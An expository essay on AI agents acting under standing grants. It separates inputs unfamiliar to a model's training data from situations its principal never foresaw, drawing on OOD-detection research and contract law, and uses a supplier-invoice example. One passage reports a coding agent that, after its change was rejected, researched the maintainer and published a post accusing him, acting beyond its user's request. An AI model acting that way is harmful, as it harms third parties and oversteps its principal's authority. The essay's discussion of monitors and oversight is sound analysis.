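# Novelty relative to training data and novelty relative to a principal's foresight

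## Standing authority and two ways a situation can be new

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that acts for a person or organization, called its principal. It sends messages, edits files, books travel or pays bills, and it works out many of the steps in between without further instruction. A principal who does not want to approve every step can give the agent a grant, which is advance permission to take a whole class of actions. An agent with a grant will eventually meet a new situation, either because the situation is unusual relative to the model's training data or because the principal did not think of it when she gave the permission. Either can happen without the other, though much of the writing on agents treats them as a single problem.

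### Principals, agents and grants

Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2026) takes the language of agency from common law and economics. In the common law, an agent is someone who agrees to act on another person's behalf and under that person's control. Economists use the same terms more broadly, for any arrangement in which one party delegates work to another, whose conduct may depart from what the first party wanted. Kolt applies both ideas to AI systems, along with the legal scholar Tamar Frankel's 1983 remark that people are able to use delegated power for more purposes than they may. For example, an employee with a company card is able to buy a holiday with it but is not permitted to.

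One reason for a principal to grant standing authority, rather than approve each action as it comes up, is that AI agents now decide so much for themselves. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of failures in delegation, contrasts them with older automated tools, which had a fixed set of actions and a predefined workflow. A user of an AI agent also hands over much of the authority over how to do the task, so she would have many more decisions to approve.

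People are bad at approving long streams of decisions. In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper that OpenAI published in December 2023, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues recommend human approval for actions too important to get wrong, such as a large and irreversible transfer of money. They also warn that a user with many approvals to give must give each one quickly and with less thought, until approval becomes a rubber stamp. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study based on interviews with software practitioners and a follow-up survey, partly supports this. It found that how closely people watched their agents depended on how risky the task felt and how far they trusted the agent, but also on time and fatigue. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) borrow from management research the idea of a span of control, the limit on how many workers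 one manager can supervise. They ask how many agents a human expert could oversee without excessive fatigue and with an acceptably low error rate. They don't give a number, but requiring approval for every action would reach the limit fastest.

Organizations faced this problem long before AI agents existed, and they mostly handled it by approving rules instead of each decision. A department head, for example, may sign for purchases up to a set amount without anyone above her reviewing each one. *Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) proposes the same arrangement for AI agents.

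Suppose the owner of a small furniture company lets an AI agent pay supplier invoices of up to 5,000 euros without asking her. The agent reads the invoices as they arrive, orders the bank transfers, and refers anything larger to her for a decision. This saves her several hours a month, but she learns of the smaller payments only afterwards, from the bank statement. She set the limit at 5,000 euros because she judged that a mistake below that size would cost less than the time it takes to prevent it.

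Armesto and Kolb would write her grant as a set. They call it a delegation envelope and define it as

$$D = \{a \in A : \sigma(a) \wedge \epsilon(a) \wedge \pi(a) \wedge \iota(a)\}$$

Here *A* contains every action that the agent could take, and *D* contains those that meet all four conditions: the action answers the task that the principal set (σ), rests on admissible evidence (ε), follows a permitted procedure (π), and lies within the agent's institutional authority (ι). The agent acts alone inside *D*, asks at the boundary, and must escalate or abstain outside it. In the paper's example, an agent that rebooks business travel may act alone if the flight is domestic, the cabin stays the same and the fare rises by no more than 200. An increase close to that cap is a reason to ask. For the furniture company, the conditions would be that the document is a real supplier's invoice, the agent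 consulted the current records, the money goes out through the approved bank channel, and the sum is 5,000 euros or less.

The proposal is conceptual, and Armesto and Kolb report no experiment. Writing the conditions down is useful because it exposes points that nobody has settled yet. But a condition gets onto the list only if somebody thinks of it, and Armesto and Kolb note that "authorized" in their sense means authorized under an explicit policy, which may itself be incomplete. *Expecting the Unexpected* (Marron, Pollack and colleagues, 2020) gives reasons to think that any such list will stay incomplete. It argues that engineers of autonomous systems try to prepare for every foreseeable event but always miss some, because people invent new things, users put a system to work in more places and more ways than its makers pictured, and overlooked events can also occur together. A company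 owner who spends an afternoon on her payment rules is no better able to foresee every case.

### The two kinds of novelty

Suppose the owner takes a stand at a trade fair in Tbilisi and hires a local caterer. The bill, for 310 euros, comes as a photograph of a handwritten sheet in Georgian. Very little in the model's training data looked like this, so the bill is unfamiliar to the model, or out-of-distribution in machine learning terms (the exact definition takes some care). This unfamiliarity concerns the model's evidence, and so affects how reliable its output is. The agent might misread a digit and send 3,100 euros, which is still below the limit. But the agent may pay the bill regardless of how unfamiliar it looks, because the owner hired the caterer herself, expected the bill, and wanted the agent to handle small expenses like this.

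Now suppose that her workshop manager orders 29,400 euros' worth of oak, and the timber merchant bills for it in six invoices of 4,900 euros each. The agent reads all six correctly. Billing by instalments is common, and the model's training data presumably contained a great deal of text about it. But the owner set the limit so that every large purchase would need her approval, and it did not occur to her that one might be split into small invoices. The situation is therefore unforeseen by the principal, which bears on whether her grant entitles the agent to act. The wording of the grant seems to permit the payments, but her reason for the limit counts against them. Reading the invoices more accurately would not settle the question.

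Either of these facts can change without the other. If the company switches to a model trained on thousands of Georgian receipts, the caterer's bill is no longer unfamiliar, but the owner still had not foreseen the oak when she gave the permission. If instead she rewrites the grant so that the limit applies to the whole order, she has dealt with the oak, but the caterer's handwriting is no easier for the model to read. The relevant dates also differ, because the training data stop at a point the developer chose, whereas what the owner had foreseen depends on the day she gave the permission.

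Recent work on agents distinguishes being reliable from being entitled to act, even where novelty is not the subject. Armesto and Kolb hold that the quality of an answer is separable from the quality of its authorization. One of their examples is a legal assistant that drafts a correct clause but has no authority to send it. *Babysitting AI Agents* makes the related point that an agent may satisfy the evaluations built into a system and still fail the user who delegated the task. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), a proposal for access control, treats delegation as a contract that fixes who may act for whom, under what constraints and for what purposes. Purpose is the least specified part of the owner's grant, because she wrote down the constraint but not her reason for it.

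### How the two get run together

*Requirements for Recognition and Rapid Response to Unfamiliar Events* (Wray, Jones and Laird, 2025), a paper about robots and other agents that must cope with the unexpected, illustrates both kinds of novelty. It opens with the observation that general agents will meet situations "outside their past experience, beyond the scope of design or training". Past experience and training are matters of data, while design scope depends on what people assumed. Wray and colleagues explain that nobody can train an agent for everything it might meet in an open world on a finite budget, so developers make explicit and implicit assumptions about where it will operate, which together make up the design scope. For example, a team building a self-driving car for North America may reasonably train it only to drive on the right.

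After joining the two, the paper separates them in its introduction, where out-of-distribution situations differ in quantity from what the agent has met before and out-of-design-scope situations differ in kind. A few paragraphs later it joins them again, in a table of out-of-design-scope situations that lists "out of distribution" as the first of three categories. The example for that category is a car that learned on roads with limits below 100 miles an hour and is ordered to go much faster. The second example is a lane-following system that meets snow for the first time, and the third is a vehicle near an active volcano that cannot tell lava from rock.

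All of these are failures of competence. The car at high speed has no driving policy for that situation, and the table doesn't cover whether anyone has permitted it to drive so fast. "Design scope" also refers only to the assumptions of the people who built the agent. The paper doesn't consider a customer who later puts the finished agent in charge of her company's payments, with assumptions the builders never heard about. This focus is sensible for a paper on resilience, but it affects what counts as a good response. One of Wray and colleagues' eight requirements is perseverance, which means that an agent should keep to its mission when it first encounters a strange situation. They mark down a drone that returns to base when something unexpected happens, partly because it has abandoned its task. If it is unclear whether the principal still wants the task done, stopping may be the right response,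 but under this requirement it is a defect.

Other papers join the two kinds of novelty with "or". *An Online Data-Driven Emergency-Response Method for Autonomous Agents in Unforeseen Situations* (Maguire, Ketz and colleagues, 2021) aims to handle situations very different from those an agent has been "trained or designed to address", but explains the difficulty entirely in terms of training: the observations fall outside the distribution for which the developers optimized the agent. Although the title refers to unforeseen situations, the method measures unfamiliarity. *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) defines its field by changes that lie outside the training data or by conditions that violate the designer's implicit or explicit assumptions.

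Holder and colleagues also describe SAIL-ON, a research programme that ran from 2019 to 2023 under DARPA, the American defence research agency. It tested whether agents could detect and adapt to novelties in games, simulations and image recognition. In earlier experiments, the people who designed an agent had often designed its tests as well, so they knew in advance what novelties it would face. Here too, the foresight at issue belonged to the designers, and SAIL-ON put a firewall between the two groups to keep it from making the experiment unfair.

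Some researchers have noticed that a novel thing must be novel to someone or something. Muhammad, Sarathy and colleagues (2021), in *A Novelty-Centric Agent Architecture for Changing Worlds*, write that novelty is in the eye of the beholder and ask whose novelty a designer should evaluate, "the agent's or ours?", where "ours" refers to designers and evaluators. *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments* (2023) separates novelty relative to an agent's experience from novelty as a change in the environment itself, and criticizes the use of the same word for both in two lines of research. *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (2020) locates novelty in the world, in what the agent can observe, or in the agent's internal state. None of these schemes includes the person who gave the agent its authority.

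### What the confusion costs

A designer who confuses the two kinds of novelty is likely to build one alarm and expect it to detect both. Suppose the furniture company's software measures how unusual each invoice looks to the model and holds the unusual ones for the owner. It holds the Georgian bill, so she has to deal with 310 euros she already knew about. The six timber invoices look like thousands of others, so it pays out 29,400 euros without asking her.

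An alarm tied only to what the owner foresaw fails differently. It might catch the oak, but it would let the caterer's bill through despite the misread digit, because she foresaw small bills from suppliers she hired herself. It would also interrupt her over things she had never considered and would not care about, such as a supplier that starts sending its invoices through an online portal.

Something like the timber case has already happened. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of failures between people and their agents, describes a coding agent built on the OpenClaw software that submitted a change to a project. The maintainer rejected it because an AI system had generated it. The agent then searched for information about him and published a post accusing him of discriminatory gatekeeping. This falls in the taxonomy's category of agents acting on people, issues or contexts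 that the user's request had not covered. Searching the web and writing an indignant post are routine for a language model, so an alarm for unfamiliar inputs would probably not have gone off.

Needless questions also do harm beyond the time they take. If Shavit and colleagues are right about rubber-stamping, an owner who has approved a dozen odd-looking but harmless invoices will give less attention to the next question, which may be the one about the oak.

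## When an input is unusual relative to training data

The caterer's bill from Tbilisi was unfamiliar to the model, but a program needs a definition of "unfamiliar" to detect such inputs. Machine learning has several, and they sometimes classify the same input differently. In all of them, researchers assume that the training examples came from a probability distribution, which makes some inputs more likely than others, and they compare a new input with that distribution. Inputs that fit it are in-distribution, and the rest are out-of-distribution (OOD).

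### Four ways to be unusual

Two small systems show how the definitions differ. The first, from *Using Semantic Information for Defining and Detecting OOD Inputs* (Kaur, Ji and colleagues, 2023), is an image classifier that sorts photographs of birds into sitting and flying. Its training photographs show birds sitting in trees and birds flying in the sky. The second, from *AP-OOD* (2026), is a language model that summarizes news articles.

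An input may have a low probability density. Its density is roughly the chance that the process yields something in a small region around the input, divided by the region's size. A photograph of an owl at dusk, half hidden by a branch, might have a low density for the bird classifier, because the process could have produced it but seldom would. A news report in rhyming verse might likewise have a low density for the summarizer.

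An input may also lie outside the support, which is the set of inputs that the process can produce at all. If the developers collected images of birds only in trees and sky, an image of a bird on snow lies outside the support. A cooking recipe lies outside the support of a collection of news. The edge of the support is hard to find in practice, though it seems to be a sharper boundary than low density. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, point out that adding even the slightest Gaussian noise to a collection's images gives every possible image a density above zero. The neural networks that estimate such distributions also spread some probability over the whole input space, so nobody can use them to find the edge of the support.

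The other two definitions depend on what has changed. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, describes the data as a joint distribution P(X, Y) of inputs X and labels Y. When the background changes but the categories stay the same, as with a sitting bird on snow or a news article full of scanning errors, only P(X) shifts, which the survey calls covariate shift. When a new category appears, such as a dog among sitting and flying birds or a recipe among news articles, P(Y) shifts as well, which is called semantic shift.

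Most research on detection looks only for new categories, because developers want a model to cope with a changed background. By that standard, a detector should let the Georgian bill through because it is still a supplier's bill, even though the handwriting might make the agent misread a digit. Yang and colleagues give a second definition, under which a detector should find inputs to which the model "cannot or does not want to generalize". Whether a model can generalize is a fact about the model, but the people who run it have to decide whether it should. In medical image classification, for example, they may prefer a model that rejects anything that differs from its training data.

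### Why low density does not make an anomaly

An obvious way to detect unusual inputs is to estimate the density of the training data and flag any input whose density falls below a threshold. Several research groups tried this and got odd results. For example, models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, failed to flag photographs of house numbers. Le Lan and Dinh showed that such failures, often attributed to poor density estimates, would remain even with a perfect estimate, because density depends on how the data are encoded.

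Suppose that the goods the furniture company buys range in price from 10 cents to 100 euros per piece, and that prices are spread evenly over the orders of magnitude, so that a third of the items cost between 10 cents and 1 euro, a third between 1 and 10 euros, and a third between 10 and 100. The density at price *x* is then 1/(6.91*x*), where 6.91 is the natural logarithm of 1,000. A hinge at 50 cents has a density of 0.29, and a table leg at 50 euros has a density of 0.0029, a hundredth as much. A detector based on price alone that flags the 5 percent of items with the lowest density will flag everything above about 71 euros.

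Now suppose that the software records the same prices as pieces per euro. The hinge becomes 2 and the table leg becomes 0.02. For any smooth, invertible re-encoding *f* of a single number, the density changes by the rule

$$p_{f(X)}(f(x)) = \frac{p_X(x)}{|f'(x)|}$$

Here *f*(*x*) = 1/*x*, so the divisor is 1/*x*², which equals 4 for the hinge and 0.0004 for the table leg. The hinge's density falls to 0.072 and the table leg's rises to 7.2. The detector still flags the least dense 5 percent, but these are now the items cheaper than about 14 cents and no longer the expensive goods. The company's purchases have not changed. If the software stored the logarithm of the price instead, every item would have the same density and the detector would have no basis for flagging one over another.

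Le Lan and Dinh prove that this holds generally. For any distribution with a positive density on a convex region, some invertible re-encoding makes the density uniform, and another can give each point almost any chosen density. In two or more dimensions, a re-encoding can swap the densities of a normal point and an anomalous one without changing the overall distribution. Typicality tests, which check whether an input's log-density is close to the average, fail in the same way, because every input passes once the density is uniform.

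Le Lan and Dinh argue that ordinary recording choices re-encode data even when nobody is trying to fool a detector, since camera sensors, image processing and downsampling all transform a scene before any model receives it. Their formula covers only continuous data, so it does not apply directly to text. But they argue that something similar happens with text, because the way a developer splits it into tokens (the units a language model reads) affects whether two similar strings count as the same thing, and so how probable each is.

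The probability of a range of values does not change when the data is re-encoded. In the price example, 2.9 percent of items cost between 45 and 55 cents and 2.9 percent cost between 45 and 55 euros, however the software stores the prices. But someone has to choose the ranges. With bands 10 cents wide, the band around 50 euros would hold only 0.03 percent of the items, so those items would look very rare. The ratio of two densities also stays the same under re-encoding, because the correction factor cancels, but someone has to supply the second density, which is a guess at how anomalies are distributed.

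A detector needs somebody's judgement about which features matter. *Detecting semantic anomalies* (Ahmed and Courville, 2019) argues that detection without a context is "too broad to be meaningful". Its example is a picture of a kitchen with a bed in the middle. The picture is anomalous if the task is to classify scenes, but if the task is to recognize objects, the model should identify the bed as it would any other.

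### What a classifier's scores measure

Many detectors derive a score from an ordinary classifier, trained to tell the training categories apart, instead of estimating a density. Uncertainty scores are high when the classifier's probabilities don't clearly favor one category, which suggests that the input is unfamiliar. Feature-distance scores measure how far the classifier's internal representation of the input lies from its representations of the training examples.

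In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, the extended version of an ICML position paper, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that neither score indicates whether the input came from a different distribution. They give the example of a classifier trained only on cats and dogs that receives a picture of an airplane. If the airplane shares the features that separate cats from dogs, the classifier may label it a dog with high confidence, because nothing in its training required it to represent the difference between animals and airplanes.

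Their experiments show the same failure. They trained a network to classify pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with about 95 percent accuracy, and then gave it pictures of dogs. The Mahalanobis distance, a standard feature-distance score, detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537. AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a random unfamiliar input as stranger than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The network's internal representations of dogs almost entirely overlapped with those of cats.

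Researchers tested whether uncertainty scores could separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones, using 14 image classifiers and three sets of images from outside the training categories. They set each threshold to accept 95 percent of the familiar images. The simplest score, the probability of the most likely category, also accepted 66.5 percent of the unfamiliar images on average, and three other uncertainty scores accepted more than 60 percent. The scores did worse with a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. With thresholds set the same way, they accepted about 95 percent of the sentence pairs from one outside collection and 83 to 88 percent from another.

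The uncertainty scores also produce false alarms. Some pictures in the training collection show several objects, so more than one label is correct and the classifier is rightly uncertain. These pictures are in-distribution by construction, but the scores barely separated them from unfamiliar ones, with an AUROC of about 0.6.

Larger models are better at detecting unfamiliar inputs, but the improvement with size is slow. Li and colleagues estimated a ceiling for feature-based detectors by training a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, which no real detector could do in advance. Even with the largest model, trained on internet-scale data, this classifier had an error of over 5 percent on the hardest set. Adding an "anything else" category helped only when its examples resembled the inputs that came later. One model was trained on keyboards and porcupines,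 with cups and skyscrapers as "anything else". It recognized bottles and cans as something else but did badly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

A better density model would not be enough to identify unfamiliar inputs either. Suppose that familiar data follow a normal distribution around 0 and unfamiliar data follow one around 2, both with standard deviation 1. The points −2 and 2 have the same density among the familiar data. But 2 is about 7 times as likely among the unfamiliar data as among the familiar, while −2 is about 400 times as likely among the familiar data as among the unfamiliar. A detector needs the ratio of the two densities, which requires some idea of what the unfamiliar data are like.

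Li and colleagues also describe a collection of 1,000 dog breeds and 10 cat breeds. A model that tracks the frequency of each breed would treat a typical dog as 100 times more unusual than any cat, which doesn't help someone who wants to find animals that are neither dogs nor cats. Whether an input counts as unusual depends on how finely one describes it, and they conclude that the definition of out-of-distribution is "ultimately user-defined".

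For a classifier, the training labels mostly fix that level. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space*, ask whether a sketch of a dog, or a dog of a breed missing from the training data, ought to count as out-of-distribution for a model that knows the category "dog". They analyse a linear classifier whose categories have centres μ₁, …, μₖ. What it can notice lies in the space that the differences between these centres span:

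$$S = \mathrm{span}\{\mu_1 - \mu_2, \ldots, \mu_{k-1} - \mu_k\}$$

Once training has converged, the classifier's output no longer responds to anything outside *S*, so it cannot distinguish two groups of inputs that differ only outside *S*, however large the difference. ImageNet, a large photograph collection, has many separate labels for dog breeds, so a model trained on it should be able to detect a new breed. CIFAR-10 has only one label for dogs, so breed lies outside *S*. The proof assumes that each category follows a normal distribution, and extending it to other networks requires further assumptions. Still, it offers an explanation for the dogs that Li's network could not distinguish from cats, since separating airplanes, cats and trucks did not require the features that distinguish cats from dogs.

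### Novelty against an intended distribution

If somebody has to choose what counts as unusual, one could build the choice into the definition. Kaur and colleagues propose to compare an input with the distribution that a classifier is meant to handle, which is wider than the one it learned from. They write 𝒟 for the training distribution and 𝒟_I for the intended distribution, whose support contains the whole support of 𝒟 and more besides. The intended set of inputs is then

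$$\mathcal{X}_I = \{x \in \mathcal{X} : \mathcal{D}_I(x) > \epsilon\}$$

for some small positive ε. An input counts as out-of-distribution if the intended distribution gives a low probability to its semantically relevant part, which in the bird example is the bird without its background. A bird on snow therefore belongs to the intended set even though no training picture showed one. A dog doesn't, and neither does a tree with no bird in it, or a photograph too dark to label.

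Kaur and colleagues treat the set of possible images as countable, so 𝒟_I(*x*) is a probability rather than a density, and an invertible re-encoding would leave it unchanged. This answers Le Lan and Dinh's objection, but only by requiring a judgement about which part of a picture is relevant instead.

To apply the definition, their main detector uses a segmentation network to assign each pixel to a training category or to the background, then averages the network's confidence over the non-background pixels. They tested it on pictures that shared misleading features with the training data. For a classifier trained to tell waterbirds from landbirds, the test pictures showed water or land without any bird. The new detector caught 99 percent of these, while five earlier detectors caught between 23 and 42 percent. For a classifier trained on photographs of celebrities to tell grey hair from other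 colours, the test pictures showed bald men. The new detector caught 74 percent of these, while the earlier ones caught between 16 and 29 percent.

These are large gains, although the tests suit the method well, because the missing bird or hair is exactly what a segmentation network is trained to locate. The intention behind 𝒟_I also comes from the classifier's designer, and the detector is given it almost entirely through the class labels. In a second version, an expert helps to specify the relevant part of the picture. A designer who wanted the bird classifier used only in daylight, or only for counting birds in a nature reserve, could not express that by labelling pictures as sitting or flying. The definition also leaves out the intentions of anyone who later deploys the classifier.

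### What counts as training data for a language model

So far the training data have been a fixed collection with labels. A large language model has neither a single collection nor, usually, a list of categories. Its developers first train it on an enormous body of text (pretraining), then fine-tune it on examples of instructions with good responses, and then adjust it again, for instance with data on which answers people prefer. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, define novelty separately for each stage. An input *x* is out-of-distribution with respect to stage *k* if it is unlikely under that stage's data, for example if

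$$p_{\mathcal{D}^{(k)}}(x) < \tau_k$$

where τₖ is a threshold for that stage. It is out-of-distribution for the model as a whole if this holds for some stage that matters to the task.

An input can therefore be familiar from one stage of training but not another. Wang and colleagues give the example of a coding instruction in an unusual format, which may resemble plenty of pretraining text but none of the fine-tuning examples. If the model fails, it has the knowledge but doesn't follow the instruction, and this needs a different remedy than missing knowledge would. The Georgian bill might be a similar case, since pretraining text may well include a good deal of Georgian, while the examples that taught the model to handle invoices may include none.

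The context, meaning the text a model has in front of it when it responds, also affects how predictable the next piece of text is. It isn't training data, because it leaves the model's parameters unchanged. If the owner had pasted the caterer's typed quotation into the conversation, the bill would be more predictable to the same model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length treatment of deep learning theory, adds that a language model's target distribution includes goals and interaction protocols as well as inputs. An agent that has summarized thousands of invoices in training may be in a new situation when it has to pay them.

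For convenience, researchers often measure novelty against something narrower than the full training data. In one experiment from *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025), a model receives a passage from a Harry Potter book and must name the book. Passages of 10 to 64 words count as in-distribution, and passages of 128 words count as out-of-distribution. A model that can name the book must have been trained on text about Harry Potter, so the longer passages are novel relative to the experimenters' own set of prompts.

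Even if researchers agreed to compare an input with all of the pretraining data, doing so would be hard. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) observes that web-scale corpora have blurred the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar, and many developers do not publish their corpora. Wang and colleagues call a training stage's data unobservable if no sample is available, and note that detectors that need training samples become unreliable in that case. *OODBench* (2026), a test for models that handle both images and text, estimated how much its images overlapped with the training corpora of open models. It concluded with 95 percent confidence that the overlap is at most 5 percent for at least 90 percent of such models. This is good evidence that most of the images are new to open models, but only indirect evidence that they are new to closed ones.

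### Detecting unfamiliar inputs to language models

Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, avoided the problem of unknown training data by first building a model whose data they knew completely. They trained a small language model on TinyStories, a collection of simple machine-written stories that should contain no spelling mistakes, and then introduced typing errors, which were bound to be new to it. To measure the effect, they used a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites a model's internal activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. An unfamiliar input should need more features, or come out badly reconstructed, or both. Their score adds the two signs together:

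$$F(x) = \frac{\lVert x - Dz \rVert_2^2}{s} + \sum_i z_i \log \frac{1 - p_i}{p_i}$$

Here *x* is the activation, *Dz* is its reconstruction, *s* is the typical reconstruction error, *z*ᵢ is the strength of feature *i*, and *p*ᵢ is the share of training examples in which that feature appears. Rare features raise the score: a feature that appears in 1 percent of examples has a weight of about 4.6, while one that appears in half of them has a weight of zero. When every word of the text contained an error, the small model used nearly 30 percent more features than on clean text.

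Typing errors also reduced the accuracy of larger models. Suresh and colleagues inserted them into the questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. With errors in 5 percent of the words, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, fell from 66.7 to 51.0 percent, and that of OpenAI's GPT-4o mini fell from 82.1 to 74.9 percent. A reasoning model, GPT-5-thinking-nano, dropped from 91.3 to 86.5 percent, even though most of its reasoning traces suggested that it had detected the errors. Newer models may lose less accuracy, but this result suggests that an agent can notice something odd about an input and still handle it incorrectly.

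It is less clear which data these typing errors were unusual relative to. Llama's pretraining data presumably contained many of them, since ordinary web text does. The autoencoder for Llama learned from a million chat conversations, so the score measures distance from those conversations. They may be a sensible reference for a chatbot, but using them is a choice, like the choice of encoding in the price example.

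Other methods make the reference explicit. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes a detector that compares an input's likelihood under a pretrained language model with its likelihood under a fine-tuned version of the same model. Le Lan and Dinh favoured this kind of ratio. Here, general text is the background and the fine-tuning data defines what counts as familiar. An invoice-handling company could use the detector to check whether a document looks more like its invoices than like general text.

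Uncertainty scores are harder to apply to a generative language model because it has no classifier attached, as *AP-OOD* points out. In *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026) address this by treating the choice of the next token as a classification among all possible tokens. This has the same problem Li and colleagues found with crowded photographs, since a sentence that could sensibly continue in twenty ways produces an undecided result even if it is familiar. Liu and colleagues, however, use the adapted methods to find hallucinations, meaning confident false statements, and report strong accuracy on reasoning tasks. Their detector has to catch errors whether or not the inputs were unusual, and catching errors is arguably what a monitor should be judged by.

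Wang and colleagues similarly hold that, in practice, a system needs a usable signal that the model is handling an input poorly. They would have the system work out why before it responds. A question about yesterday's news calls for a search and a twenty-digit multiplication calls for a calculator, and asking a human is one option among several. For the caterer's bill, a sharper photograph and a translation tool might be enough, so the system would not have to ask the owner.

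## When a principal has not foreseen a situation

A sharper photograph or a translation tool might be enough for the caterer's bill, but neither would help with the six timber invoices for the oak, which were legible and ordinary. They were new only relative to what the owner had in mind when she let the agent pay invoices of up to 5,000 euros. "She hadn't thought of it" could describe several states of mind, and logicians and economists have had trouble modelling even the simplest.

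### Three reasons why a grant may leave something out

There are three possible reasons why the owner's grant does not mention large orders that a supplier bills in small invoices. The possibility may never have occurred to her, as in the example so far. She may have thought of it but kept the instruction short because she judged that her suppliers would almost never do it. Or she may have thought of it and been content for the agent to pay, because her workshop manager checks every timber order. The wording of the grant is the same in all three cases.

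A possibility is unforeseen only if it never occurred to the principal. In *Recent developments in modeling unforeseen contingencies*, a survey of the economics, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998) distinguish an unforeseen event from one that somebody considered and gave zero probability. Their test is that an uninformative remark, such as that the event might or might not happen, can change the decision of a person who has not foreseen it. Suppose that, while the owner was writing the grant, her accountant had remarked that suppliers might or might not split their invoices. If the owner had never thought of this, she would have seen that the limit needed another clause. If she had already dismissed it as too rare, or was happy for the agent to pay, the remark would have changed nothing.

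According to the survey, an event can also be unforeseen if the person could have imagined it but doesn't think of it when she makes her choice. The owner knows what an instalment is, and with another hour at her desk she might well have thought of the oak.

Foreseeing something is different from permitting it. An owner who dismissed split orders as too rare foresaw them but never decided how the agent should handle them. When the oak invoices arrive, her grant gives the agent no more guidance than if she had never thought of split orders. An owner has authorized the payments only if she was content for the agent to make them.

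The difference between overlooking an event and dismissing it also affects how a careful person writes a grant. Dekel and his co-authors give the example of choosing between a long contract and a short one. A short contract has an advantage because people can anticipate the near future better than the distant future. But someone who gives distant events zero probability sees no harm in leaving them out of a contract, so she doesn't have this reason to prefer a short one. An owner who suspects she has overlooked something does, and she might set the grant to lapse after six months so that she has to review it.

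Courts face the same ambiguity when something happens that a contract does not mention. Anderlini, Felli and Postlewaite discuss several American cases in *Courts of Law and Unforeseen Contingencies*. In Mishara Construction v. Transit-Mixed Concrete (1974), the highest court of Massachusetts asked whether the parties could reasonably be thought to have foreseen the event as a real possibility and, by staying silent, assigned the risk to the party who made the promise. If so, that party had to perform. In Spalding & Son v. United States (1993), the government had cancelled a logging contract because of a fire on neighbouring land. The court upheld the cancellation and asked whether the parties had in fact considered the damage to the forest, not whether they should have.

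The owner's case comes out differently under the two courts' standards. Any experienced bookkeeper could have foreseen a split order, so it was foreseeable, but the owner did not foresee it. Anderlini and his co-authors use "unforeseen" in another sense, for events that people know may happen but cannot describe well enough to put into a contract. That would fit an owner who felt sure somebody would find a way around her limit but couldn't say how.

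### Assumptions that nobody decided to make

The owner set her limit on the size of an invoice because she wanted to see every large purchase. The limit only makes sense if the size of an invoice reflects the size of the purchase, and she never considered whether it did. The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller called this a tacit assumption. His example, in the 1947 casebook *Basic Contract Law*, is an absent-minded professor who steps from his office into the hallway while reading a book. The professor assumes that the floor will be there, and the assumption guides what he does, even though it never occurs to him that somebody might have removed the floor.

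People can rely on a tacit assumption without ever judging its failure unlikely. The professor never estimated the chance of a missing floor, but he relied on the floor as completely as if he had found that chance small, and he would have stopped if a colleague had shouted a warning. The owner likewise relied on one invoice meaning one purchase without ever forming an opinion about it. American commercial law allows for such assumptions. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, as Anderlini and his co-authors note, a seller who fails to deliver is not in breach if an event has made delivery impracticable and both sides had made the contract on the basic assumption that the event would not happen.

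In a note to section 70 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines that a man tells him to show the children a game. He teaches them to gamble with dice, and the man objects that he didn't mean that sort of game. Wittgenstein asks whether the man must have had the exclusion of dice in mind when he gave the order. He implies that the answer is no, since the man can truthfully say he did not mean gambling even though he had never thought about dice.

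What a person means is therefore not limited to what she foresaw. The owner can say "I didn't mean that" about the oak, and this need not be an excuse invented afterwards. But she cannot disown a result just because she dislikes it. If the children had learned chess and the man would have preferred football, he could not claim that his order excluded chess. He can exclude dice because most people who ask someone to teach children a game have reasons that gambling would defeat, and those reasons existed when he spoke. The owner is in a similar position if she set the limit so that she would see large purchases. A note to her bookkeeper from that week saying so would be better evidence than her annoyance at the bank statement.

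### A logic of not having thought of it

Economists usually model what a person knows with a set of states, Ω, where each state is a full description of how things might be. An event *E* is a set of states, for example all those in which it rains. At each state ω she considers some set of states possible, written *P*(ω), and she knows *E* if *E* holds in all of them:

$$K(E) = \{\omega \in \Omega : P(\omega) \subseteq E\}$$

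The sign ¬ means "not", so ¬*K*(*E*) is the set of states in which she does not know *E*. In the standard version of the model, anyone who doesn't know something knows that she doesn't know it, which logicians call negative introspection. The survey's example is a basketball fan who can go through every pair of NBA teams and notice that he doesn't know how Vancouver did against Sacramento. But if it has never occurred to him that the league might set up a team in Toulouse, he doesn't know whether it will, and he doesn't notice that he doesn't know.

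In 1994 Salvatore Modica and Aldo Rustichini defined unawareness as this double ignorance:

$$U(E) = \neg K(E) \cap \neg K(\neg K(E))$$

*Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) gives the example of a man who contracts to have a house built without foreseeing that city regulations forbid the driveway he has planned. The economist Oliver Hart had reported overlooking this when planning his own home.

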